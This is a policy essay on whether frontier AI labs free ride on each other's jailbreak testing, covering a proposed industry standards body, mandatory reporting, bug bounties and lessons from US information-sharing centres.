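A new industry body might be able to collect the money. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would be modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The new body could require members to share flaws or pay into a joint bounty, but the labs don't appear to have announced any such plan.

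### Required reporting

A government could require labs to report serious jailbreaks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that information about risks and safeguards helps other developers improve their own safety practices. The requirement would also stop a lab from keeping a finding secret so that its rival remains easier to attack.

However, a law that makes labs report the flaws they find doesn't make them look for flaws. Gordon and colleagues found that firms still spend too little on security when someone else enforces sharing. In one of their examples, two firms spend 11% less in total than would be best for the pair. A lab could even close its bounty in response to a reporting law, so that it had less to report. Suppose sharing Lab A's findings would lose it $0.25 million in business. Lab A could keep its $0.2 million gain from the bounty if sharing were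 voluntary, but would lose $0.05 million overall if the law required it to share. A reporting law would work better alongside a minimum standard for testing.

The reports also have to reach other labs. The Frontier Model Forum points out that incident reports normally go only from a company to an authority. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. It also said it would take part in a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. None of these promises requires the government to warn Anthropic's competitors.

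### What happened in other industries

From 1998 the US government encouraged industries such as banking and energy to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where companies could tell each other about attacks. Early results fit the theory of free riding. In a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. The trade magazine Network Computing wrote that these groups' members typically waited for others to share first.

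The survey is weak evidence about how ISAC members behaved, because many of the companies may not have belonged to one. Membership figures can also mislead, because a company can join just to receive warnings. InfraGard, a similar partnership led by the FBI, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003, according to figures that Gal-Or and Ghose quote. These figures are over 20 years old, and sharing groups may have improved since.

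A group of six AI labs might cooperate better than a large industry association, because each member can see roughly what the other five contribute, and they deal with each other often enough to punish one that contributes nothing. But each lab has more to lose by helping a direct competitor than a small power company has by warning another in a different state.

### Are labs free riding now?

Outsiders can't tell whether a lab loses by helping its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said the details of how members use the Forum's agreement were unclear, and the Forum's later updates give no figures.

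The labs' public behaviour is only weak evidence of whether they free ride on each other's testing. Since signing the agreement in March 2025, Anthropic has raised its top reward and OpenAI has opened a biology bounty. Neither seems to have cut its own testing to rely on the other's. Google and Meta belong to the same agreement and have no standing offer to pay for jailbreaks, which is consistent with free riding. But neither seems to have paid for jailbreaks before the agreement, and Google gives other reasons for its policy.

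The most useful missing number is the overlap between labs' findings. Two labs could measure it by having a trusted third party compare their bounty reports from the same few months and calculate what share of the vulnerability patterns appear in both sets. If the Forum extends its exchange to more developers, and the new members record their spending on finding jailbreaks before and after joining, researchers could also check whether receiving other labs' reports leads a lab to test less itself.
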